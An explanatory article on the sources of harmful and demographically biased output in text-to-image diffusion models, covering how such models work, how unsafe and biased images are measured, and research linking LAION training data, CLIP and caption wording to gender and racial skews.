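# Why text-to-image diffusion models produce harmful and biased images

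## How a prompt becomes an image, and how harm and bias are measured

Text-to-image diffusion models are neural networks that turn a written description, called the prompt, into an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Stable Diffusion, first released in 2022, and the later FLUX models are well-known open examples. These models produce sexual, violent or hateful images, sometimes when the prompt doesn't ask for them. They also show people in stereotyped ways. For example, a prompt for a doctor that doesn't mention gender yields mostly men. Researchers have variously traced these problems to the training images, the network that encodes the prompt, the network that removes the noise, and the settings a user chooses when generating an image. To weigh these explanations, readers need to know what each part does and what researchers count as an unsafe or biased image.

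### From "a photo of a doctor" to pixels

Given the prompt "a photo of a doctor", a network called the text encoder splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning in context. Early Stable Diffusion models used the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Developers usually take an encoder that has already been trained and keep it frozen, or unchanged, while they train the image generator.

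Generation starts from a grid of random numbers that is smaller than the finished picture, because running every step on full-size pixels takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, which introduced the design behind Stable Diffusion, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained a separate pair of networks. The encoder compresses an image into a small grid, called the latent, and the decoder rebuilds the image from it. At a reduction factor of 8, one of several they tested, an image 512 pixels wide becomes a grid 64 cells wide.

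The denoising network then receives the noisy grid, the current step number and the prompt's vectors, and predicts the noise in the grid. The sampling program subtracts some of that predicted noise and feeds the result back into the network. After dozens of rounds, the latent is clean, and the decoder turns it into pixels in a single pass. With the same prompt, a different starting grid produces an image of a different doctor.

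The words reach the picture through cross-attention. In the version of Rombach and colleagues, each position in the image grid produces a query vector, and each token of the prompt produces a key vector and a value vector. The layer computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. The product $QK^{\top}$ scores how well each image position matches each token, the softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and each position receives the weighted mix of the values. A patch where a face is forming can thus draw heavily on "doctor" and hardly at all on "a". Since the prompt is silent about gender, a lean toward men has to come in some other way. Either the vector for "doctor" already carries it, or the denoising network supplies it.

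### Why training copies the frequencies in the data

To train the denoising network, developers take an image with its caption $y$, compress it to a latent, mix in random noise $\epsilon$ at a randomly chosen level $t$, and ask the network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict that noise. The loss is the squared error:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z,\,y,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\left\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta\big(z_t,\,t,\,\tau(y)\big)\right\rVert^2\right]$$

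Here $z_t$ is the noisy latent and $\tau(y)$ is the encoded caption. Minimizing the squared error trains the network to reproduce how often features such as nudity or a particular gender appear in the training images, although the formula has no term for any feature of the picture. Many clean images could have produced the same noisy latent, and the prediction with the smallest expected error is an average over all of them, each weighted by its probability given that latent. That probability depends on how common the image is in training.

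As a simplified example, suppose that 80 of every 100 training images captioned "doctor" show a man, and that each image is reduced to one number, +1 for a man and −1 for a woman. At full noise the grid holds no information about the picture, so the best guess at the clean number is the average, 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which already leans toward men. As the noise decreases, the guess moves to +1 or −1, depending on where the run began. If the sampler adds no fresh randomness and takes small enough steps, every run that starts from a noise value above −0.84 ends at +1. The starting values come from a standard bell curve, so 80% of them lie above that threshold, and a perfectly trained model would show a man in 80% of its doctor images.

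Real images have many thousands of dimensions, but the argument is the same. The best noise prediction, rescaled, gives the direction in which noisy images become more probable. Following that direction from high noise to low turns random grids into images distributed like the training data. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) describes diffusion models as making new images that follow the training distribution.

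The result holds for an ideal network, prompts that resemble the training captions, and plain sampling. In practice, networks fit their data imperfectly, people write prompts unlike web captions, and nearly everyone samples with guidance, an extra push toward the prompt that changes the mix of images. Copying the mix of training images is therefore the baseline, and any departure from it needs a separate explanation. The model copies this mix separately for each caption, so a training set that is 1% pornographic will not necessarily produce 1% pornographic images for any given prompt.

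### U-Nets and transformers

The denoising network in early Stable Diffusion is a U-Net. Its layers shrink the image grid step by step to a bottleneck and then enlarge it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. Several research teams treat the bottleneck as a space in which directions correspond to meanings. The text changes the image representation through cross-attention, which leaves the encoder's word vectors unchanged.

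Stable Diffusion 3 replaced this design with a diffusion transformer. Esser and colleagues divide the latent into patches of two by two cells, turn each patch into a token, and put the image and text tokens in one sequence. Image and text tokens have separate weights but share a single attention step, so information flows both ways and the representation of "doctor" can change during generation. The prompt passes through three text encoders. *oboro* (2025), a paper on training a generator with limited data, lists them as two CLIP-type models and T5-XXL, a language model with 4.7 billion parameters.

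Stable Diffusion 3 also changed the training target. It uses rectified flow, which mixes image and noise along a straight line, $z_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,\epsilon$, and trains the network to predict the velocity $\epsilon-x_0$. Esser and colleagues show that this is equivalent to the old noise-prediction loss with different weights on the noise levels. Reweighting does not change the optimum, so the argument about frequencies still applies.

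Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025) goes further in the same direction. It couples a rectified flow transformer with Mistral-3, a 24-billion-parameter model that handles both text and images, and uses a latent space that the company retrained from scratch. Some current image generators are not diffusion models. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the one that OpenAI built into ChatGPT in March 2025 is autoregressive, which means that it produces an image piece by piece, with each piece conditioned on those before it.

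These differences limit which models a finding applies to. A result about the bottleneck, the narrow middle of a U-Net, has no direct counterpart in a transformer of this kind, which has no bottleneck. The older models are still easier to study because they were trained on LAION, a public collection of web images and captions, whereas Stability AI has not disclosed the training data for Stable Diffusion 3.

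### What counts as unsafe

An unsafe image is one that a stated policy or classifier flags as sexual, violent, hateful or otherwise harmful. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of safety classifiers, uses the 11 categories of a content policy that OpenAI wrote for its DALL·E generator. They include sexual and violent content, deception, political content and spam. The policy's definition of hate includes "negative stereotypes", so one picture can count as both unsafe and biased. LlavaGuard, a moderation model that several studies use, has nine categories, which include animal cruelty and disasters but not politics or spam. A satirical picture of a politician may therefore raise the unsafe rate in one study but not in another.

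People who apply the same list still disagree. In *UnsafeBench*, two of the researchers independently labelled 12,932 images, and a third labelled those on which they differed. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. They also set aside 2,786 images as impossible to judge.

An unsafe rate depends just as much on the prompts, and on whether it describes a bare model or a product with filters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports that unsafe images got through on 1.09% of prompts for one of its two models and 1.41% for the other. Testers wrote those prompts to provoke violations, so the figures do not describe ordinary use. They also do not describe the image model alone, because the safety system blocked another 21.9% of requests to the first model, and 89.1% of those in the sexual category. Someone who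 downloads an open model can run it at home without any such system.

### Bias against what?

Demographic bias is a gap between the mix of people a model shows and a stated reference. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, write it as a subtraction:

$$\text{Bias}(a\mid y)=Q(a\mid y)-T(a\mid y)$$

$Q$ is the share of group $a$ among the images for prompt $y$, and $T$ is the group's share in the reference distribution, which can be an even split or the distribution in the training data. Other work compares the images with workforce figures.

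The choice of baseline can change whether a model counts as biased, and in which direction. In an invented example, a model shows 60 men in 100 images of doctors, the medical workforce is 60% male, and 80% of the doctors in the training images are men. The model is biased toward men by 10 points compared with an even split, unbiased compared with the workforce, and biased toward women by 20 points compared with its training data. The last result is the opposite of bias amplification, in which the output is more skewed than the training images. If a developer retrains the model to show 50 men and 50 women, it will match the even split but be biased toward women by 10 points compared with the workforce. OpenAI declines to name a correct balance.

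An average over many prompts can hide a lack of variety within each prompt. A model could average 50% men by always drawing doctors as men and nurses as women. For prompts about a single person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", OpenAI found that 86% of the people drawn by DALL·E 3 were men, compared with 79% for the 4o generator. OpenAI also generated 20 images per prompt and checked whether more than one perceived gender appeared. With the 4o generator, this happened for 46% of prompts. For the other 54%, all 20 people appeared to be the same gender.

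### How classifiers label images, and where they err

Researchers do most of the counting with software because few studies have the resources to label tens of thousands of images by hand. A typical safety classifier uses CLIP to turn the image into a vector, then uses a small added component to classify the vector as safe or unsafe. Q16, one of the most widely used, compares the image vector with two learned text vectors, one for the morally positive class and one for the negative. Newer classifiers give a vision-language model the image and a written policy and ask it to judge the image against the policy.

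The classifiers' accuracy varies with the kind of harm. Qu and colleagues tested eight classifiers and scored them by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of unsafe images caught. The average was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images and below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. GPT-4V, the best of the eight, missed neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos. Classifiers trained only on real photographs did worse on generated images, the kind this field needs to count, because painterly styles and grid layouts caused errors.

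When unsafe images are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose a model makes 20 unsafe images in 1,000, and a classifier catches 80% of unsafe images but wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The classifier flags 16 of the 20 unsafe images and 49 of the 980 safe ones, so the study reports a rate of 6.5% instead of 2%. Comparisons between models are more reliable than absolute rates, provided the classifier has similar error rates on both models' images. To guard against this problem, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, score the same images with four classifiers and require all four to rank their models in the same order.

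Labels for gender, race and age describe only how a generated person looks, because that person has no identity to check them against. A classifier with two gender labels will assign one of them to every face. OpenAI's classifier for sorting photorealistic people in uploaded images into adults and children recognized 97% of the children but only about 78% of the adults, partly because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. If a classifier used to measure bias errs in one direction like this, its errors will look like a demographic skew in the image model being studied.

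Stereotypes that involve a situation are even harder to score automatically. Park, Min and colleagues (2026) tried Gemini-3.5-Flash as a judge in *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation*, but it matched human labels on 69.5% of images from proprietary models. They labelled their images by hand instead.

### How common biased output is now

That study recently measured how often current systems rely on stereotypes. It used 140 prompts, half in English and half in Korean, each describing two people without saying which of them did what. In one, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a ride on a phone, and one of them is struggling with the app. An image counts as biased if it gives the role to the person the stereotype suggests, counter-biased if it gives it to the other person, and neutral if the viewer cannot tell. Park and colleagues had six models generate each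 scene as a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic.

The four proprietary models, from OpenAI and Google, generated photos that were biased 25.9% of the time. The share was 9.6 percentage points higher for storyboards and 18.2 points higher for comics. Korean prompts produced biased images at a rate 7.2 points higher than English prompts did.

The comics contain more stereotyped images than the photos, but they don't lean more strongly toward the stereotype. A comic has to tell a story, so it has to give somebody the role. In the study's results by model, neutral images fall from roughly 62% of photos to 18% of comics, while counter-biased images rise from about 11% to 37%. Among the images that do assign the role, the share that follows the stereotype drops from about 70% in photos to about 54% in comics, which is close to an even split.

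The count also doesn't capture some of what the images convey. Images of a truck driver failing to help at an event showed confusion and incompetence, while those of an optometrist failing to help showed a busy schedule.

The two open diffusion models in the test, FLUX.1-dev and SDXL, scored close to zero, and 93.6% of their images were neutral. Park and colleagues attribute this to weak instruction following, since the images often left out the people or circumstances that would have made a stereotype visible. The low scores are therefore not evidence that these models are fair. The 25.9% figure applies to leading commercial products and does not show how strongly diffusion models in general lean toward stereotypes.

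### Where a cause may lie, and what would show it

A skew toward male doctors could enter at four points on the path from prompt to picture:

- the training data, if most images captioned as doctors show men;
- the text encoder, if its vector for "doctor" lies closer to "man" than to "woman";
- the denoising network, if it fills in a man wherever the prompt leaves the question open;
- guidance and sampling, if the settings turn a slight lean into a strong one.

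These explanations are compatible. A denoising network that defaults to men presumably learned to do so from its training data, so its training and its mechanism can both explain the same skew.

Correlation is the weakest evidence for any of them. Friedrich and colleagues ran the same prompts through 17 open models released between October 2022 and early 2026 and found that the share of unsafe images rose by about 6 percentage points per year of release. But the newer models differ from the older ones in data, size, architecture and text encoder, and better prompt-following alone might produce the trend. Finding the same skew in a training set and in a model's output leaves similar doubt about the cause, though a match across many occupations would be harder to attribute to chance.

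Controlled training gives much stronger evidence. Friedrich and colleagues trained one architecture repeatedly with identical settings and the same random seed, so any change in the output must come from the data. They varied only the training set, from 0% to 9.6% unsafe images and from 100,000 to 8 million images in total. Because this method is expensive, the models are small (1.2 billion parameters in this case, against 32 billion for the open version of FLUX.2). It also doesn't show where in the network the effect occurs.

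To answer that question, researchers change one component of a trained model, keep everything else fixed and look at the images. This is a real experiment, but it is easy to read too much into the results. In *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) started with a Stable Diffusion model that mostly depicted doctors as men. They used the model to generate pictures of female faces, then searched for a vector that, when added at the bottleneck, let the frozen network reconstruct those pictures from the prompt "a photo of a face". They found a vector for men in the same way. Adding one of the two vectors at random, with equal probability, balanced the genders of the doctors.

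The experiment proves that the bottleneck can control perceived gender, but the male default may have come from elsewhere. The even split came from the random draw that Li and colleagues added, which could balance the images wherever the default originated.

An intervention gives better evidence of a cause when it removes something. If researchers switch off a component that is active in ordinary runs, and the skew disappears while the doctor, the coat and the picture quality stay the same, then the skew depended on that component. The evidence would be stronger still if copying the component's activity into another run turned a run that would otherwise have produced a woman into one that produced a man. Many published interventions add something instead, because they were designed to fix the images, which didn't require knowing what had gone wrong.

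## What the training images show about people, and how well it predicts the model's bias

The simplest explanation for a skew toward male doctors is that the model repeats the pairings in its training data. If most images captioned "doctor" show men, most generated doctors will be men. An ideal network would behave this way, but Stable Diffusion is not ideal, so the explanation needs to be tested. The test compares, for each of many words, the share of women among training images whose captions contain the word with the share of women among the images the model generates for it.

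Until recently, nobody had the first number for a whole training collection. Web captions often leave out the gender of the person pictured, so researchers worked with small subsets or used workforce statistics instead. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a whole LAION collection of about 400 million web images and captions.

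### Labelling 200 million people

LAION distributes links to images, and links go dead over time. Girrbach and colleagues used a copy from September 2022 that holds 375.7 million image-caption pairs, about 91% of the original. They ran YOLO11, a detection network that draws a box around each person it finds, and kept every box with a confidence of at least 25%. They set the threshold low because they could discard false boxes later but could not recover people the network had missed. This produced 276.8 million boxes. An annotator checked 200 images and found that the boxes were right in 82.5% of them. Another 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% the network had missed at least one person.

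Many of the boxes were too small to judge. The team shrank photographs that already had human labels and found that automatic gender labels no longer reliably matched the human ones when the shorter side of a box was under 30 pixels. They dropped the boxes below that size, which left 199.9 million across 107.5 million images.

To label these boxes, the team trained its own classifier. Three vision-language models first labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as female, male, mixed (people of both genders in one box) or unclear. The team then chose 25,000 boxes for each label. All three models had to agree on the label, except for about a quarter of the mixed boxes, where two were enough. The classifier trained on 80% of this set and matched 97.2% of the labels in a held-out part. That figure overstates the classifier's accuracy, because the set excludes most of the cases that the three models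 found hard. On two datasets with human labels, the classifier scored 95% and 90%. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the lower score partly to errors in the human labels.

For perceived race, a box became a training example for a group only if all three models assigned it to that group and the caption also contained a related word, such as the name of a country. The models' labels matched the caption for 33.5% of the candidate boxes in the "Black" category but only 2.7% in the "Latino" category. The resulting classifier was right on about 87% of held-out images. Two people then labelled 648 images by hand. The classifier's agreement with them was 0.638 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), and their agreement with each other was 0.654. A better classifier would therefore not help much, because people often disagree about which group someone appears to belong to. In the same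 check, the classifier never confused men with women, but it sometimes assigned a gender based on clothing when the annotators had chosen "unclear".

### Who appears, and beside which words

Men appear in 42% of the boxes and women in 35%, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Among boxes with a clear label, about 55% show men, a mild imbalance. A model that copied only this overall ratio would draw about 55 of every 100 doctors as men. Stronger skews must have another source, probably the pairing of particular words with particular people.

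The imbalance is larger for perceived race. The classifier labels about 28% of boxes White, roughly four times as many as the next largest group, Black. It labels more than half the boxes "unclear", and it wrongly gives White people that label more often than other groups, so the true White share is probably higher. Girrbach and colleagues found a similar mix in CC12M, another web collection, which suggests these proportions are not unique to LAION.

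The analysis of pairings covered images whose captions contain at least one of 63 crime-related words, including "criminal", "terrorist" and "arrest", and excluded images with unclear or mixed people. In the remaining images, men's share was 57% above its usual level in the dataset. The share of people perceived as Middle Eastern was 206% above its usual level, and the share perceived as Black was 51% above. The shares perceived as Latino, Southeast Asian and South Asian were each between 13% and 20% above, while those perceived as White and East Asian were each 22% below.

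These changes are relative, so an increase of 206% means that Middle Eastern-looking people make up about three times their usual share, which is small. The count also doesn't show what role each person plays. A man pictured beside the word "arrest" may be the suspect, the police officer or a passer-by, and the word list includes "prosecution" and "battery", which have innocent uses. These distinctions matter less in training than they would to a human reader. The network receives the picture and caption with no note on who played which role, so it can learn to associate the word with the officer's appearance as easily as with the suspect's.

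Other measures show similar patterns. Among captions that were not neutral in tone, 33% were negative for images of men, 21% for women and 40% for people perceived as Middle Eastern. When a vision-language model described each person, some topics were unusually common for particular groups: weapons and the military for Middle Eastern men, basketball and assault for Black men, and beauty pageants and pregnancy for White women. Although captions for images of women were less often negative than those for men, a hate-speech detector gave them higher scores, and many of the highest-scoring captions were pornographic.

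### From captions to generated images

With these labels, Girrbach and colleagues could test whether the pairings carry over to Stable Diffusion. The test had four steps:

1. They took words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", from two earlier studies. Keeping only words that occur at least 100 times in LAION-400M left 2,261 from one study and 356 from the other.
2. For each word, they found the images whose captions contain it, kept those that show only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women.
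3. They generated images from prompts such as "A picture of a sailor" with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. They continued until they had 100 images with exactly one person of clear perceived gender, or had made 500 attempts, and again calculated the share of women.
4. They plotted the second share against the first and fitted a straight line.

The two shares rose together, with a correlation of 0.80 for both models. A fitted line had an R-squared of 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 0.63 for version 1.4.

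They ran a parallel test on CLIP models that other developers had trained on LAION-400M itself. CLIP doesn't generate images, so the team measured whether the vector for a word $c$ lies closer to pictures of women, $F$, or pictures of men, $M$:

$$d(c)=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in F}\cos(x,c)-\text{mean}_{y\in M}\cos(y,c)}{\text{stddev}_{w\in F\cup M}\cos(w,c)}$$

A positive value means the word leans toward women. For the longer word list, the share of women in the data predicted this lean with an R-squared between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on which photographs the team used as $F$ and $M$. The fit was best with photographs from LAION-400M. The fit was weaker for the shorter word list, which contains more adjectives and general terms that often appear in captions unrelated to people.

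### What an R-squared of 0.64 means

Girrbach and colleagues summarize their result as a linear fit that predicts 60–70% of the models' gender bias. It is easy to misread this as meaning that the data cause 60–70% of the bias. R-squared measures something narrower, namely how much of the variation between words the line accounts for:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_c (y_c-\hat{y}_c)^2}{\sum_c (y_c-\bar{y})^2}$$

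Here $y_c$ is the share of women in the model's images for word $c$, $\hat{y}_c$ is the line's prediction, and $\bar{y}$ is the average of $y_c$ over all words. R-squared is 1 if every point falls on the line and 0 if the line predicts no better than the average.

R-squared can be perfect even when a model doesn't reproduce the proportions in its training data. Suppose women make up 10%, 50% and 90% of the training images for three occupations. One model generates 0%, 40% and 80% women, which adds a bias toward men in every occupation. Another generates 30%, 50% and 70%, which halves the skew in the two unbalanced occupations. R-squared is 1 for both models because each model's percentages, plotted against the training percentages, lie exactly on a straight line. The models differ in the slope and height of that line, which R-squared doesn't measure.

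A value of 0.64 also leaves room for large errors on individual words. The line's typical error is 0.6 (the square root of 1 − 0.64) times the standard deviation of the generated shares. If that standard deviation were 30 percentage points, the line would typically miss by 18 points. It would be accurate enough to predict that the model draws more women for "nurse" than for "sailor", but not to predict closely what share of women it draws for either.

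The test is also correlational. Nobody changed the data and retrained the model, so the match between LAION's images and Stable Diffusion's could have another cause. One plausible cause is the text encoder in these versions of Stable Diffusion, OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on a separate web collection that OpenAI has not published. If nurses in that collection are also mostly women, the share in LAION would predict Stable Diffusion's output even if the skew came entirely from the encoder. The result is still strong evidence against explanations that leave out web data altogether, because a quirk of the architecture or the sampler would not be expected to match LAION's proportions across so many words.

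### What the line misses

Some of the remaining variation is probably measurement error. Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 trained on subsets of LAION-5B, which is much larger than the labeled collection, and Girrbach and colleagues had to assume that the two have similar proportions. A word that occurs 100 times may also have only a few dozen usable images after those with no people, or with both men and women, are removed. Errors like these would lower R-squared even if the model copied its own training data exactly, as would any mismatch between short prompts such as "A picture of a sailor" and the longer captions in the data.

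Indirect associations may explain another part. In a hypothetical example, captions with "welder" might rarely accompany pictures of people but often contain "factory" and "helmet", which appear with pictures of men elsewhere in the data. The model could then learn to draw welders as men without seeing many male welders. Counting how often "welder" appears with pictures of men would miss this association. Girrbach and colleagues consider indirect associations the most promising direction for better predictions, but they have not tested them. They also mention the training algorithm and how it samples the data as possible factors, which they could examine only by training models from scratch.

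The relationship also doesn't look linear. The Stable Diffusion results suggest an S-shaped curve, in which a moderate skew in the data becomes an extreme one in the output. But a more flexible curve improved R-squared by only one to three points, partly because the pattern is lopsided, with many words that mostly accompany women in the data still producing mostly images of men. Copying direct pairings can't explain this, and the test doesn't identify what does.

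The fit is also weak within narrow groups of words. Girrbach and colleagues repeated the CLIP test with 59 crime words and 42 personality traits and found only a weak positive correlation in each group. Every crime word except "felony" leaned male in both the data and CLIP. They attribute the poor fit to the small number of words. Another likely reason is that words that all lean the same way leave little variation to predict. The data thus predict that crime words will lean male, but only weakly predict how far each one will lean.

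### Race, crime labels and the growth of LAION

Girrbach and colleagues call the transfer test inconclusive for race because too few captions pair the chosen words with people whom the classifier labels as non-White. The 51% and 206% figures for crime words therefore describe the training data, and there is no matching measurement of the images Stable Diffusion generates. The researchers suggest training on rebalanced data to settle the question.

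Earlier audits of LAION looked at race more directly, although they examined captions and CLIP models rather than generated images. In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared LAION-400M with its successor LAION-2B-en, which has about 2 billion English image-caption pairs. They sampled 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B-en, and scored them with a program that detects hateful, targeted and aggressive language. The program flagged 0.298% of the LAION-400M captions and 0.344% of the LAION-2B-en captions.

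The increase is too large to be sampling error, but it amounts to fewer than 5 extra captions in every 10,000. It may also come mostly from how the larger collection was built rather than from its size. LAION's creators used CLIP to discard images that didn't match their captions, and they lowered the required similarity score from 0.30 to 0.28 for the larger collection. Birhane and colleagues name the lower threshold as a possible cause, and say the larger crawl may also have reached worse parts of the web.

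Later that year the team checked whether LAION's filter for explicit images also removes hateful text. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) reports that 0.24% of the images the filter rated safe still had captions that were likely to be hateful. Some of the worst captions, including ones about sexual violence against women, came with inoffensive pictures. A filter that checks only images can't catch such a pair, and a model trained on the pair learns to connect the abusive words with an ordinary picture of a woman.

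The 2023 scaling study by Birhane and colleagues also tested two CLIP models of the same design, one trained on each collection, on 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Database. Everyone in these portraits wears the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression. The models matched each face to one of eight labels: "human being", four labels for animals and three for wrongdoers, including "criminal". The model trained on the larger collection labelled 77.4% of the Black men "criminal", up from 14% with the smaller collection, and 41.3% of the Black women, up from 21.2%.

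The result looked less clear a year later, when *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 14 CLIP models of several sizes. The table shows the share of men in each group whom three of the model designs labelled "criminal" when trained on the smaller and larger datasets.

| CLIP design | Black men | Latino men | White men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
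| ViT-B-16 (smaller) | 89% → 49% | 84% → 38% | 63% → 27% | 42% → 10% |
| ViT-B-32 (smaller) | 99% → 80% | 98% → 51% | 89% → 33% | 89% → 10% |
| ViT-L-14 (larger) | 12% → 77% | 2% → 71% | 8% → 61% | 0% → 29% |

More training data raised the rate in the larger design and lowered it in both smaller ones, so the data alone can't determine the outcome. The rate for White men in the larger design also rose by 53 points, which suggests a general shift toward the label "criminal" on top of any racial difference. Still, in all six models, Black men received the label most often and Asian men least often. Latino men received it more often than White men in every model except the larger design trained on the smaller collection.

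According to both papers, a different set of labels, another wording of the test sentence or a different model could reverse the result. The researchers also could not control the number of training rounds and other settings. The absolute rates therefore mean little, since they come from a forced choice in which seven of the eight options are insulting. The fact that Black men came first in every model is better evidence that CLIP absorbs racial associations from web data, and it is consistent with the crime-word counts for Black people. But this result concerns CLIP as a classifier, and how CLIP labels photographs does not measure how an image generator would draw a criminal.

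In *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) studied facial impression biases, the snap judgments people make about someone's character from their face. The larger a CLIP model's training set, the more closely the structure of its biases resembled that of human biases. Stable Diffusion models that use CLIP as a text encoder also showed these biases, and in one of them, SDXL-Turbo, they overlapped with racial bias.

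### Occupations in the data, in CLIP and in the output

In an earlier study, *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) tried to trace gender bias through the whole system. They measured gender skew for about 150 occupations in LAION, in CLIP and in the output of Stable Diffusion 1.5. For each occupation, they used CLIP to find LAION images that resemble a phrase such as "A photo of the face of a firefighter", which gave them 1.83 million images in total. They then generated 250 images per occupation from the same phrases and used the same classifier to label perceived gender in both sets.

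The association test for CLIP measured how close the model places pictures of men and women to pictures of other things. Pictures of men were closer to those of science, engineering and careers, and pictures of women were closer to those of the arts, caregiving and family. The effect sizes were around 0.6 standard deviations, and two of the three grew to about 1.5 when the test compared White men with Black women. These effect sizes can't be treated as a middle stage between the other two measurements, which are shares of women. The test also used CLIP's image half, whereas Stable Diffusion uses only the text half.

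Friedrich and colleagues compared the skew for each occupation in LAION with the skew in Stable Diffusion's output. They counted a skew as reflected if the shares in the two sets of images were within 4 percentage points of each other. Otherwise, they counted it as amplified if the output was further from an even split and reduced if it was closer. Stable Diffusion amplified the skew for 56% of occupations, reflected it for 22% and reduced it for 22%. Coaches were about as skewed in the generated images as in LAION, and designers were less skewed. Teachers were close to evenly split in LAION but not in the generated images.

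Some of this scatter is chance. With 250 images and a true share of 50%, about one occupation in five would fall outside the 4-point band by chance alone. But among skewed occupations, chance should produce amplification and reduction about equally often, and amplification was more than twice as common. The typical output was also further from an even split than the data, both for the 86 occupations that leaned male and for the 64 that leaned female.

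One weakness of this comparison is that Friedrich and colleagues used CLIP to select the LAION images for each occupation, so CLIP's own associations could have shaped the sample. If CLIP links firefighters with men, the sample may leave out pictures of women at fire stations. The researchers set a low similarity threshold to limit this, but their 1.83 million images are still those that CLIP matched to a phrase. These may differ from the captioned images from which Stable Diffusion learned the word "firefighter".

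## Whether training exaggerates the skew in the data

Stable Diffusion exaggerated the skew in its training data for more than half of the occupations that Friedrich and colleagues tested in 2023. An ideal network would only copy that skew, so either training adds to it or the researchers compared the output with the wrong part of the data.

### Why the plain word "engineer" goes with men

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured amplification as the extra distance from an even split:

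$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

Here $G$ is the percentage of women among the generated images for an occupation, and $T$ is the percentage among its training images. A positive value means the output is more skewed than the data. In the paper's example, women make up 25% of the training images of engineers and 10% of the generated ones. The output is 40 points from an even split and the data are 25 points from it, so the amplification is 15 points.

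The 25% covers every training image whose caption contains "engineer". Many of those captions also give the person's gender, as in "female engineer", and women appear in 40% of the images with these captions. Where the caption gives no gender, women appear in only about 10%. The prompts in these tests don't give a gender either, so 10% is the fairer comparison, and setting $T$ to 10 gives an amplification of zero.

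The gap arises because people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Among the training images of mechanics, 68% of those showing women have a caption that states the gender, compared with 30% of those showing men. As a result, the captions that say "mechanic" without a gender mostly describe men. Since the model learns a separate gender ratio for each kind of caption, it can reproduce the data accurately and still draw a smaller share of women for the prompt "mechanic" than appears across all the mechanic images.

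Seshadri and colleagues tested this explanation on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 with 62 occupations. They used four prompts for each occupation and generated 500 images per prompt. They labelled perceived gender with CLIP and kept only images with a single face and a label to which CLIP assigned a probability of at least 90%. For the training data, they took 500 LAION images per occupation, first from all images whose captions contained the occupation's name and then from narrower groups. The table gives the amplification for version 1.4 in percentage points, and the results for version 1.5 were similar.

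| Training captions used for comparison | Average of four prompts | "A photo of the face of…" | "A portrait photo of…" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that contain the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Only those that give no gender | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Only those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Similar to the prompt and no gender | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

The team used Sentence-BERT, a network that turns sentences into vectors, to find the 500 captions most similar to each prompt. This also helps with words that have several meanings. For example, captions with "president" often refer to the head of a company or a local association, while Stable Diffusion generates images of heads of state, often American ones. The captions closest to the prompt also mostly refer to heads of state. Together, the two adjustments remove about two-thirds of the apparent amplification.

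In a final test, Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions as prompts and generated ten images for each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points, partly because about 60% of the captions state a gender and the images matched it 98% of the time. For captions that give no gender, amplification was 2.05 points.

### What caption wording leaves unexplained

The remaining 2.05 points of amplification are few, but a statistical test found that they were unlikely to be due to chance. Some ordinary prompts had more amplification left after both adjustments, with 8.72 points for "a portrait photo of" compared with 1.11 for "a photo of the face of". Wording can even change which gender is in the majority, as "a portrait photo of an attorney" gives mostly men and "a photo of an attorney at work" gives mostly women. Seshadri and colleagues suspect there are other mismatches between captions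 and prompts but don't identify them.

The final test used captions the model had seen in training, so some of the match could come from remembering particular images. Like the comparison by Girrbach and colleagues, the study can't separate a skew in CLIP's text encoder from one that the denoising network adds.

The averages also leave out occupations whose majority gender changes between the data and the output, which the formula would misdescribe. A word with 60% women in the data and 30% in the output would score +10, as if the model had exaggerated the skew, when it had reversed it. These reversals matter because Girrbach and colleagues found many words that mostly accompany women in LAION but produce mostly men. Captions' tendency to mention gender when it is unexpected doesn't explain this. In a mostly female job, captions would specify gender for the men, so the images captioned with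 only the job title would be even more heavily female.

When someone asks for an engineer, 10% of the generated images still show women, whichever training images the researchers choose for comparison. But the extra skew now probably comes from the way people write captions rather than from the network. If so, training on different captions should change the proportion of women.

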